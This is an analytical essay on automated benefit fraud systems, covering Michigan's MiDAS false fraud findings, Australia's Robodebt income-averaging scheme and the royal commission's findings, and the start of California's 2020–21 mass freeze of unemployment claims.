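American states pay unemployment benefits from trust funds and can borrow from the federal government when the money runs out. Michigan borrowed heavily after the 2008 financial crisis, when its unemployment rate peaked at 15.3%. By 2010 it owed $3.8 billion (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Wolf and Holland (2011), in *Unemployment Insurance Interest Liability*, told state legislators that about $106 million in interest was due in September 2011. Carr adds that around this time the state's Auditor General found that the unemployment agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

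The agency replaced its 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $44 million. Charette lists three aims in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*: to pay only people who were entitled to benefits, to handle claims faster, and to cut costs by eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of the workforce. Each aim is reasonable, but someone has to check the claims the system flags, and the savings depended on having fewer people to do it.

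The agency hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, to advise on fraud detection and manage the project. Its advice became public through a lawsuit by five claimants, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes it in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020). CSG urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered doing so too punitive. It also suggested that the system recommend a decision for an examiner to review, and that an examiner who disagreed send the case to a manager for approval. Under this rule, agreeing with the computer would have been less work than disagreeing, even for an examiner who didn't particularly trust it.

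The state's tender document, which CSG helped to prepare, did not require an examiner. The district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021) quotes the tender's requirement that the software be able to decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". The software also had to issue determinations automatically when someone did not return a questionnaire.

### From a quarterly wage report to a fraud finding

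Under Michigan law, fraud required both an overpayment and an intentional false statement or omission that mattered to the claim. The court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020) sets out the procedure that MiDAS used to establish this:

1. MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter, and flagged people who had both wages and benefits in the same quarter.
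2. The agency asked the employer what the person had earned in each week. If the employer did not itemise the wages, MiDAS divided the quarterly total equally among the 13 weeks.
3. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It reviewed claims from the previous six years, so many recipients had long since stopped drawing benefits. People who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud or eligibility.
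4. Paperless claimants had 10 days to answer and the others had 14. If they missed the deadline, the rules treated the silence as intentional fraud.
5. MiDAS issued the determination, usually at night, followed by a bill for the overpayment, the penalty and interest of 1% a month.
6. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency demanded payment. It could then take tax refunds and part of the person's wages.

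The penalty was four times the overpayment if the overpayment was $500 or more. For smaller sums it was double, rising to four times for a repeat offence.

Because step 2 averaged income over the whole quarter, someone who worked for the first six weeks and then honestly claimed benefits for the other seven would appear to have earned wages in all seven.

Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice crediting her with $733.45 every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The agency said it had overpaid her by $362 in each of those 13 weeks, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole argued that the identical amounts came from averaging. She later admitted fraud in a court settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case is poor evidence that the system accused honest people.

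Claimants who answered the questionnaire could also trigger a finding of fraud by accident. One question listed eight possible reasons for believing they were entitled to benefits. None was simply that the person had been out of work and eligible, so someone with that answer had to choose "Other". If a claimant ticked "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified the claim, the rules produced a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had denied any intent to deceive in the previous question. CSG had recommended telling claimants plainly that the form concerned fraud and how much they might owe. The agency left this out, and it also dropped the old form's warning about what would happen if they did not reply.

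Some claimants' answers never reached MiDAS. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* (2017), a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a man who faxed his form to the agency. Staff scanned it into a document store that MiDAS could not read, so nobody processed the information. In another case, the agency's representative conceded at an April 2014 hearing that the claimant had committed no fraud, and the judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The agency did not stop the automatic findings until more than fifteen months later.

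### Most of the fraud findings did not survive review

In 2016 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. It gave partial results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, gave the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

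| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by computer alone, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% (6,872) |
| Resolved by computer, final count of August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count of August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The final count covers 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, so a claimant's failure to appeal was very weak evidence that the finding was right. Appeals had settled only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the combined total.

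FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* reported from the Auditor General's February 2016 audit that judges had affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings appealed to them. The other 92% includes findings that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so judges did not clear all of those appellants. In appeals that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time.

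The district court refers to 67,740 individuals, but this is almost certainly the number of cases. The agency's reviewed and appealed cases add up to 67,739, and the agency says they involved 49,910 people.

A claimant could also owe money after a reversal. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Someone with Cole's bill would then no longer owe the $18,824 penalty but might owe the whole $4,706. Charging a person five times what she owes is still a serious error. The agency was judging its own past work, though, and its claim cannot hold for every case. In 72% of the reversals reported in May 2017, or about 4,900 cases, the finding had relied on averaged wages. The agency reversed these unless an employer supplied the weekly figures, without which it could hardly know whether it had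 overpaid the person.

### Staff involvement was often a poor check

The difference between 85% and 44% does not show that human checking halved the error rate. The cases were not comparable, because nobody assigned them to the computer or to staff at random. Many of the computer's findings came from questionnaires that claimants had not returned. In the review that followed a 2017 court settlement, examiners overturned every finding based on a failure to respond. This raised the reversal rate for any group with many such cases, whether or not the people in it had been honest.

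The comparison also omits the flags that staff dismissed. If an investigator phoned the employer about a flag and closed the case, there was no fraud finding to review later. Human checking may therefore have prevented many more errors than these figures suggest, but the number can't be calculated from them.

The line between the groups is unclear. In May 2017 the agency described more than 20,000 cases as auto-adjudicated, and by August it counted 40,195 that were "resolved by way of computer program". If all 22,427 cases from the first review are among these, the reversal rate for the rest was about 75%. The district court also reports an agency estimate that only 14.8% of the findings might have come from what the claimants' lawyers called auto-adjudication. Using the August count, the share is 64%. The share depends on which steps a person had to perform. An employee could click to record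 that no questionnaire had arrived, and the computer would complete the remaining steps.

These figures do show that having a person involved was not enough to prevent mistakes. Staff could make the fraud determination themselves, but they applied the same decision rules as MiDAS. An investigator who had only averaged wages had no more information than MiDAS about which weeks the claimant had worked. To correct the mistake, someone had to get the weekly wages from the employer, which the agency admitted was often difficult. In another 15% of the May reversals, reviewers got new information by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5% the missing information had reached the agency after its original decision.

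Michelle Davison's case shows how little a review by staff could involve. An employee opened an investigation in October 2014, and MiDAS sent Davison a questionnaire. In November the post office returned a different letter that the agency had sent to the same address. In December she phoned about her online account and gave the address of a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and 17 days after the call it issued a fraud finding. An examiner swore that he had decided the case and that his manager had approved it. The court noted that Davison's memory was hazy and that her online account showed frequent activity, so she may have had some chance to see the accusation. She won a late appeal in 2017.

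In August 2015 the agency began requiring trained staff to make all fraud determinations. John Philo, a lawyer for accused claimants, doubted that much had changed. He told Michigan Public, in *Rep. Levin*, that in dozens of hearings the official who had signed the finding could not identify a basis for it. Another lawyer for claimants, Rachael Kohl, later told Michigan Public (2020) that staff review had dramatically reduced false accusations. Neither lawyer gave a count. The new checks may have started badly and improved.

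### The penalties went to the agency's own account

When Michigan recovered an overpayment, the money went back to the trust fund that pays benefits. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 14*, passed in 2011, penalties and interest went instead into a contingent fund that paid for the agency's administration and the interest on federal loans. If Cole had paid her bill in full, $4,706 would have gone to the trust fund and $18,824 to the contingent fund. The present law, *MCL 421.10*, also lets the state spend the contingent fund's money on training workers.

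The Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group, reports that the fund's penalty account grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $154.7 million in 2016. Charette puts the account at more than $69 million just over a year after MiDAS started. The legislature benefited as well as the agency, taking $10 million to help balance the state budget.

Not all of this growth came from false accusations. Employers' penalties and interest go into the same account, as Gielczyk (2019) explains in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*. The Talent Investment Agency said refunds to people whose fraud findings it had reversed came to just over $20.8 million. Even if all of that money had gone into the penalty account, it would explain less than a seventh of the increase. The rest must include employers' payments and penalties for real fraud, and perhaps also wrongful penalties that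 nobody reversed.

Kohl argues in *Automated Stategraft* that the state enriched itself with money it had no evidence that people owed, and that it knew what the system was doing. The first claim is well supported. It is much harder to show that the prospect of this income shaped the system. Carr names raising revenue among the aims of MiDAS but cites no planning document for it, and Charette's list of objectives does not include it. The design documents that the district court quotes deal with speed, automation and the staff's reluctance to find fraud. They are good evidence that managers wanted more findings with less labour, a motive that could have produced the same system even if the state had kept none of the penalty money.

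The income could still have made managers slower to fix MiDAS once it was running. They had plenty of warnings. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", though it is unclear which director received it. The Detroit Free Press' *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency* describes records in which agency managers complained about administrative judges who criticised MiDAS. A senior official in the hearing system then put pressure on the judges. But managers might also have resisted criticism out of embarrassment or because they believed the system worked. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, testified that apart from a "hiccup here or there" MiDAS did what they expected.

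Collection staff had no duty to look for mistakes either. The head of the collection unit testified that she could not stop proceedings, and the bankruptcy unit assembled files for the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud findings were valid. On 4 January 2017 the agency went to court to stop Patti Jo Cahoo, another of the claimants, from clearing her debt through bankruptcy. It reversed her fraud finding about a month later. Michigan had separated recovery from fraud decisions, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would suggest, but before the reviews it assigned nobody to recheck findings after the appeal deadline.

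### Michigan stopped the automatic findings but disputed that they were illegal

The agency switched off auto-adjudication on 7 August 2015. Three days later, Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) still reported officials' claim that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud. Moffett-Massey testified that she ordered the change because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often, but Kohl quotes the vendor as recalling that officials acted only when the matter became "a big enough issue in the papers". By then claimants had also sued the state in federal court.

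In September the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that a computer could not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. That November the department formally found six violations of federal law, including using averaged wages and finding intent without having staff assess the claimant's credibility. The district court later pointed out that Michigan law had already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims.

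The state settled the federal suit in February 2017, agreeing to review the old findings and keep the reforms (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people that July, according to the Associated Press (2017). The legislature then banned fraud determinations based solely on discrepancies a computer found and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment.

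The five claimants who sued the officials and contractors had less success. The district court refused to let them represent everyone accused through MiDAS, because claimants had received different notices and staff had been involved to different degrees. In 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, ruled in favour of Moffett-Massey and Geskey. None of the four claimants still suing the two had lost benefits they were receiving at the time, and the agency had sent them notices months or years before it took any money. The judges held that no clearly established law forbade this procedure. They did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

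A separate case in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, ended in a $20 million settlement in January 2024. Carr puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, so the settlement averages roughly $6,700 each.

### In 2023 auditors found the penalties too low

The Auditor General first criticised the agency for leaving fraud penalties uncollected and then, after MiDAS, for accusing people without proper grounds or explanation. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) covers the April 2016 audit, in which the auditors gave their most serious rating to the agency's failure to tell people clearly why it had accused them. They had also criticised how the agency handled letters that came back undelivered.

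By December 2023, lawmakers were again worried about too little enforcement. An audit of the unemployment agency's work during the COVID-19 pandemic found that it had calculated penalties too low and had paid people who were dead or in prison. WEMU's *House lawmakers hear from OAG, UIA over fifth pandemic-related unemployment audit* reports that the agency's director, Julia Dale, blamed leadership turnover, staff shortages and a faulty computer system. Democrats on the House committees were satisfied with her answers. Tom Kunse, a Republican, complained that the agency had paid dead people and "didn't go back after the money".

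In principle, the agency could meet the auditors' demands by charging the lawful penalty to people who committed fraud and to no one else. But it needs staff to tell who committed fraud, and the cheapest way to answer a complaint about missing penalties is to have a computer add them to more bills. Each audit also covered only some of the agency's mistakes, so managers could improve their results in the next audit while another kind of error grew. Dale told legislators that the history of false accusations made the replacement for MiDAS a "high stakes game". The auditors planned to wait a couple of years before resuming their work, to give the agency a chance to install the new system.

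## Australia: Robodebt and savings already counted in the budget

The Australian government included the expected proceeds of Robodebt, a scheme to recover old overpayments from welfare claimants, in its budget before a pilot had shown whether the method worked. These were booked savings, meaning money that a budget counts as saved before a control has produced it. The Dutch coalition agreement of 2010 did something similar on a much smaller scale. Michigan's agency, by contrast, could spend penalties only after it had collected them.

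Robodebt ran under several official names from 2015 until November 2019. A royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) led by Catherine Holmes investigated it and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her preface and overview. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) condenses her more detailed chapters for senior officials.

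### The budget needed 866,857 reviews

In May 2015 the government adopted a package called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of this was to come from one measure, which compared the earnings claimants had declared with what employers had reported to the tax office. A February briefing to ministers put the savings from that measure at A$1.2 billion, and the March proposal to Cabinet put them at A$1.1 billion before costs. Both figures were based on the assumption that the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, would review 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13.

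Put simply, a figure like this is the product of three numbers:

booked savings = reviews × share of reviews that find a debt × average debt.

Once the budget has fixed the total, managers who find fewer or smaller debts than expected must either order more reviews or report a shortfall, so an official who correctly cancels a debt adds to the problem. Reaching A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews requires an average of about A$1,270 per review, including those that find nothing. If careful checking showed that half of the expected debt did not exist, the average would fall to A$635, and Human Services would need about 1.73 million reviews, twice the number of cases it had flagged.

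Staff also could not have completed this many reviews in the old way. They had been reviewing about 20,000 discrepancies a year, so 866,857 would have taken them 43 years. They had also chosen the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Holmes thought that these files had probably already yielded most of the money owed for those years, and that the planners had treated each remaining discrepancy as a debt.

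### Claimants had to find the payslips

Under the old procedure, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. Robodebt used the same tax data but removed most of these upfront checks.

| | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office figure | a reason for staff to look at the file | the main evidence of income, even if nobody had confirmed it |
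| Who obtained pay details | staff, from the employer if necessary | the claimant |
| If the claimant did not explain the discrepancy | staff could require the employer to give details | the system averaged the employer's figure over the period and raised a debt |
| Contact | a compliance officer | a website |
| Years covered | one at a time | several past years at once |

Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no work. Averaging was sometimes lawful. Staff had occasionally used it before, usually when the claimant agreed that the result matched a steady income. Robodebt applied it to people who had not confirmed that their income was steady, including those who had never seen the letter.

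A claimant could also trigger a debt by correctly confirming their income. The letter named an employer, an amount and a period, which was often the whole financial year even if the job had lasted three months. People who logged on and confirmed the amount got no warning that the system would then spread it across the year.

Disproving a debt was often difficult. The letters asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, while the department's website told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed and others would not help. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website. Holmes found that minimising contact with staff was "vital to the anticipated savings". This is one of the clearest links in the record between savings already counted in the budget and the lack of checking by staff.

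Anyone who failed to disprove the debt could also receive a 10% penalty. Holmes found no evidence that anyone had considered the legal grounds for the penalty, which required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income. The department took repayments out of current benefits and could seize former claimants' tax refunds.

### Early results showed that averaging would be wrong

Human Services knew quite early that the calculation was unreliable. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand. The percentage does not show how large the differences were, but the department had no basis for treating the average as an established fact.

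In May and June 2015, the department tested the process on 2,600 people, with staff doing the work that the website would later do. About 60% did not respond, many more than the budget had assumed. In Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission calls this result "alarming" because about 60% of the planned reviews, or some 520,000, would probably end in inaccurate debts.

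Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary (its most senior official). According to an email of 25 November 2015, the brief was "not progressing to the Secretary". The commission could not establish why, but suggested that Campbell might have preferred to hear the results orally, or that nobody wanted to bring her bad news.

The website went into full operation in September 2016, and the department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it had once reviewed in a year. By the department's own figures, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system by 27 January 2017, had debts based on averaging.

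The department nevertheless defended the system by announcing that about 80% of the letters it had sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. This was the share of flags that became determinations, and it was a poor measure of the system's precision. The system created a debt when a person did not answer, so the 80% included people whose income nobody had checked. Critics who called the remaining 20% the error rate were therefore understating it.

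### Managers wanted reviews and savings

The idea of averaging tax data came from the compliance branch of Human Services, where Scott Britton and Jayson Ryman worked, rather than from an order from the top. By 2014 they were under increasing pressure to carry out more reviews, because the government regarded welfare compliance as a dependable source of savings. In a June 2014 minute, the branch proposed the new method and claimed that the law already allowed it. It had misread a provision that permitted averaging only in specific circumstances. Neither man was a lawyer, and the commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that the method was unlawful.

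Some colleagues had doubts before the proposal reached ministers. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch, was uneasy in 2014 about putting it forward untested. The commission concluded that worries about the half-finished proposal went unspoken or unheard because of a perceived need to "just get it done". Britton testified about the pressure to get the measure through and the fear of delivering bad news.

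The pressure continued after the scheme began. The commission found that managers measured success by "the numbers of reviews completed and the amount of savings achieved". Reports to the minister in 2016 described record numbers of reviews and left out the problems staff had raised. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had been warning her superiors since early that year that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 an anonymous Centrelink worker alleged that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence claimants had already supplied. If so, the department was refusing to use a check that would have taken little effort. It publicly said the worker's claims were incorrect, but then introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

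Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, gave the most direct evidence that targets had blocked a fix. She realised in about September 2016 that the system was averaging the income of more people than planned, and suggested a "major response" to her superior, Malisa Golightly. According to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul*, Harfield testified that Golightly reacted angrily and that she could not persuade her to depart from the direction to "deliver the numbers". She also testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more reviews. Golightly had died before the hearing and could not give her own account. Harfield conceded that she had cared less about correcting the averaging than about persuading more claimants to respond online.

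### The legal advice disappeared from the proposal

A second ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare law and policy, and its staff objected from the start. In late 2014 one of its lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 a colleague emailed Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, strongly advising against the proposal. Wilson later agreed that the legal advice described in the email was unequivocal.

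Human Services could have dropped averaging or asked parliament to change the law. Changing the law would have meant rewriting the terms of benefits that people had received and spent years earlier, and Holmes thought it would certainly have met opposition. Instead, Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal, removed every mention of averaging and legislation from a draft briefing.

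After further objections from Social Services, the briefing of 12 February told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March, a draft of the Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was needed. The version that Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved on 25 March did not mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

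The commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately misled Cabinet. It also found that Campbell knew the document was misleading and said nothing, because she knew that Morrison wanted the scheme and that the government could not achieve the promised savings without averaging. Campbell called her failure to correct it an oversight, but the commission did not believe her.

Morrison blamed officials for leaving out the advice and told the inquiry that the scheme would not have gone ahead if they had included it. But he had signed a briefing that mentioned the need for legislation. The commission found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why that need had disappeared within weeks, but it thought Marise Payne, the minister for human services, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal.

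### Most reviews came after the public outcry

In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, and there was a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, to explain why averaging produced errors. Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point.

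About 81% of the 1.15 million reviews belonged to the programmes that came after the first wave of complaints. A footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives figures from a commission exhibit: 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 in the programme that replaced the first version early that year, and 247,459 in a programme that began in October 2018.

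From February to August 2017 the department paused income averaging for people who had not started or finished their reviews, and Tudge had staff carry out a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. But he would not reconsider averaging itself or the rule that claimants had to disprove a debt. He believed the Cabinet decision bound him to carry out both. The commission accepted this, but pointed out that he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

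The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was one of three outside checks that could have ended the scheme much earlier. He began an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services first gave him a new in-house legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort and cited no legislation or case law. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials provided it but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. His April 2017 report accepted the scheme's rules, and ministers then cited it in reply to critics.

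Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept using averaging on everyone else. It did not appeal, and first-level decisions were not public, so other claimants could not easily learn that people in their position were winning.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the opinion finalised and did not act on it. It took two claimants' cases in the Federal Court, *Masterton* and *Amato*, to make the government address whether averaging was lawful. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged data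 alone. Soon afterwards it settled *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

### The savings became refunds

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a briefing by the Australian financial regulator APRA, reports that Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme in June that year. Claimants settled a class action in November 2020, on the day set for trial. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives figures for compensation and the agencies' costs.

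| When | Amount | What it was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | A$1.1 billion | savings forecast from the first measure, before costs | Tasmanian Times |
| From 2020 | A$746 million | refunds to some 381,000 people | Tasmanian Times |
| From 2020 | A$1.751 billion | debts cancelled | Tasmanian Times |
| Late 2022 | A$112 million | compensation to about 400,000 people | Money magazine |
| Reported in 2023 | A$971 million | costs to government agencies | Money magazine |

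The refunds averaged about A$1,960 a person. The compensation averaged about A$280, and more than half of the recipients got less than A$300. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a second legal claim, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

Some of the 381,000 people had been overpaid, so not all were strictly victims of wrongful determinations. The government refunded them too because it had used averaging to calculate their debts. The number also leaves out people whose wrong debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything. Holmes accepted that irregular earnings were hard to report correctly. Many discrepancies were therefore real, and a careful review could have recovered some money lawfully.

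The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme refers to the "unreality" of the projected savings. The planners had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, two of the three numbers used in the forecast. They also expected the website to replace staff, but it worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer enquiries. The scheme cost the agencies nearly as much as the A$1.1 billion that the first measure was supposed to save. That comparison is rough, because the costs cover the scheme's whole life, while later budgets extended it to more years and booked more savings. Even so, all the money the department had collected on averaged debts was refunded.

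### How far the targets explain Robodebt

*How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, an Australian National University policy brief on work by Jacob Priergaard, traces the pressure for savings back about 30 years. It says central departments require agencies to offset new spending almost every year. Because Social Services made policy and Human Services only delivered it, each had to find its own savings. Human Services could do this by becoming more efficient or by enforcing the rules more strictly. Robodebt offered both, because it raised more debts and needed fewer staff for each one.

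This explains well why someone in a compliance branch would propose such a scheme in 2014. But if the pressure had existed for three decades, it does not by itself explain why the department removed the check in 2015. Data matching had grown throughout that time while people kept making the decisions. The change, as the brief also notes, was to automate the whole process, from the calculation to the debt notice. The pressure also did not affect everyone in the same way. Social Services had to find savings too, but its staff still wrote advice that was an obstacle to saving A$1.2 billion.

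In 2015 the concealed advice was closely connected with the savings target, so the two are not really rival explanations. If Cabinet had known that averaging was unlawful, it would have had to change the law, pay staff to obtain payslips or give up most of the savings. The commission made this connection explicitly in its finding about Campbell, but the finding is an inference about her state of mind, and she denied it.

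The motives changed in 2017. Campbell stopped her officials from obtaining a legal opinion that the acting secretary had requested that January, and the commission found that she feared exposing the scheme to the Ombudsman. It also found that Tudge wanted to "save face" after endorsing the system so publicly. By then, officials and ministers had reasons to defend Robodebt that didn't depend on the budgeted savings. The six-month suspension of averaging for unfinished reviews also shows that the government could change its plan when it was embarrassed enough.

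Ministers' hostility to claimants is harder to separate from the pressure to save money, because the same ministers wanted both savings and a reputation for toughness. Morrison promised in January 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In December 2016 Tudge told people with debts, "We will find you, we will track you down", and added that they might go to prison. The commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was tiny, and found that Tudge knew this and did nothing to correct the confusion between fraud and innocent overpayment. His attitude did particular damage once people began to complain, when his office and the department used the media to counter-attack. The commission called his use of claimants' information in the media an abuse of power.

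Weak oversight explains why the scheme lasted, but not why officials designed it. A sceptical report from the Ombudsman in April 2017 might have prevented most of the 928,751 later reviews, but it could not have prevented the first 220,439.

The argument that the targets drove decisions is therefore strongest for those made between 2014 and 2016, when managers planned the reviews, kept staff out of them, ignored the pilot and resisted Harfield's repair. The commission or a witness connected each of these decisions with savings or review numbers. A different minister or a more honest Cabinet proposal might have stopped the scheme despite the same target. But it is hard to see why anyone would have planned 866,857 reviews, or accepted an average as proof, if the government had not needed the money for its budget.

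### New budget rules deal with the concealed advice

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Commission found that Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either of them for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

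The other four were Morrison, Campbell, the Social Services official Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services. The investigators found that none of them had engaged in corrupt conduct as the anti-corruption law defines it. That is a narrower question than whether they did their jobs properly, and the investigators did not re-examine the scheme as a whole.

They made no new recommendations, because they considered the royal commission's changes to the budget process enough to prevent this kind of corruption and reported that the government had carried them out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) lists six such changes. Under the first four, a spending proposal must state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that point and describe the legal risks in specific language. It must also state whether the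 government's own solicitor agrees with the advice. These rules would have made the rewriting of February and March 2015 much harder.

The other two changes require the departments to document the assumptions behind a compliance measure's savings figure and give them to the finance department to test. In 2015 this might have led someone to ask how many claimants would answer a letter about a job they had left four years earlier, and what the department would do about those who didn't.

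Neither change removes the incentive, because an agency can document its assumptions perfectly and still have to find a fixed sum, with no deduction for debts it should never have raised. The ANU brief therefore argues that Australia must reform the demand for annual savings and bring policy and service delivery closer together. It adds that these arrangements did not make Robodebt inevitable and do not excuse breaking the law. The brief is less convincing when it treats the tiny amount of fraud as a sign that compliance work has little purpose, because honest mistakes about irregular earnings also cost money.

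The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected a further proposal from Holmes's closing observations, to repeal the exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. Ministers argued that Cabinet needs confidentiality to receive frank advice, but officials withheld the most important advice from Cabinet in March 2015, when it already had that confidentiality.

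## California: a mass freeze of unemployment claims after heavy fraud losses

Around New Year 2021, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) stopped payment on about 1.4 million unemployment claims that a contractor's software had flagged. Robodebt's planners had greatly overestimated what claimants owed, but EDD really had lost billions of dollars to identity thieves, some of whom were still drawing benefits. Public anger about those losses is the most likely reason EDD stopped the payments before asking people to prove who they were.

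### Thieves found a benefit with few checks

About 40,000 Californians apply for unemployment insurance in a normal week, but the weekly average rose to 500,000 in the first two months of the pandemic. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the California legislature's nonpartisan adviser on spending, explains in *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022) why criminals also applied. A new federal programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), covered self-employed people, who have no employer to confirm their wages or object to a false claim. Applicants could also claim for all the weeks since they lost their work, so the first payment could be thousands of dollars.

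The California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021) gives an example of how much someone could collect with a stolen identity.
An applicant filed on 3 August 2020 and claimed to have lost work on 2 February. EDD paid almost $22,000 for the 26 weeks in between and never managed to confirm the applicant's identity.

EDD also made several expensive mistakes. Until late July, two employees stopped suspicious claims by hand, working from daily reports that could list more than 1,000. From April to August, EDD waived an alert that blocked payment to people whose identity it doubted, because managers wrongly believed that other safeguards would catch those claims. The waiver cost about $1 billion. EDD also paid an estimated $810 million on claims in prisoners' names. In 2016, 35 states were comparing claims with state prison records, but in 2020 EDD told the legislature that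 it was still considering doing so.

The California State Auditor put suspicious payments at $10.4 billion of the $111 billion paid between March and December 2020. The state administration later estimated the total for the whole pandemic at about $20 billion, 94% of it in federal programmes. Both totals depend heavily on claims where EDD could not confirm the person's identity, so they include some payments to honest people.

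By the autumn it was much harder to start a false claim. EDD stopped automatic backdating in September, and in October it introduced ID.me, a commercial service that compares an applicant's photo or video with an identity document. New PUA claims fell steeply, but anyone who had started a claim before October could keep collecting benefits.

### EDD had already frozen 344,000 bank cards

EDD paid benefits onto debit cards issued by Bank of America. In September 2020 the bank sent EDD a list of accounts that looked fraudulent, and EDD told the bank to freeze 344,000 cards, including 73,000 that the bank had not listed. EDD had no plan for unfreezing the cards that belonged to real claimants.

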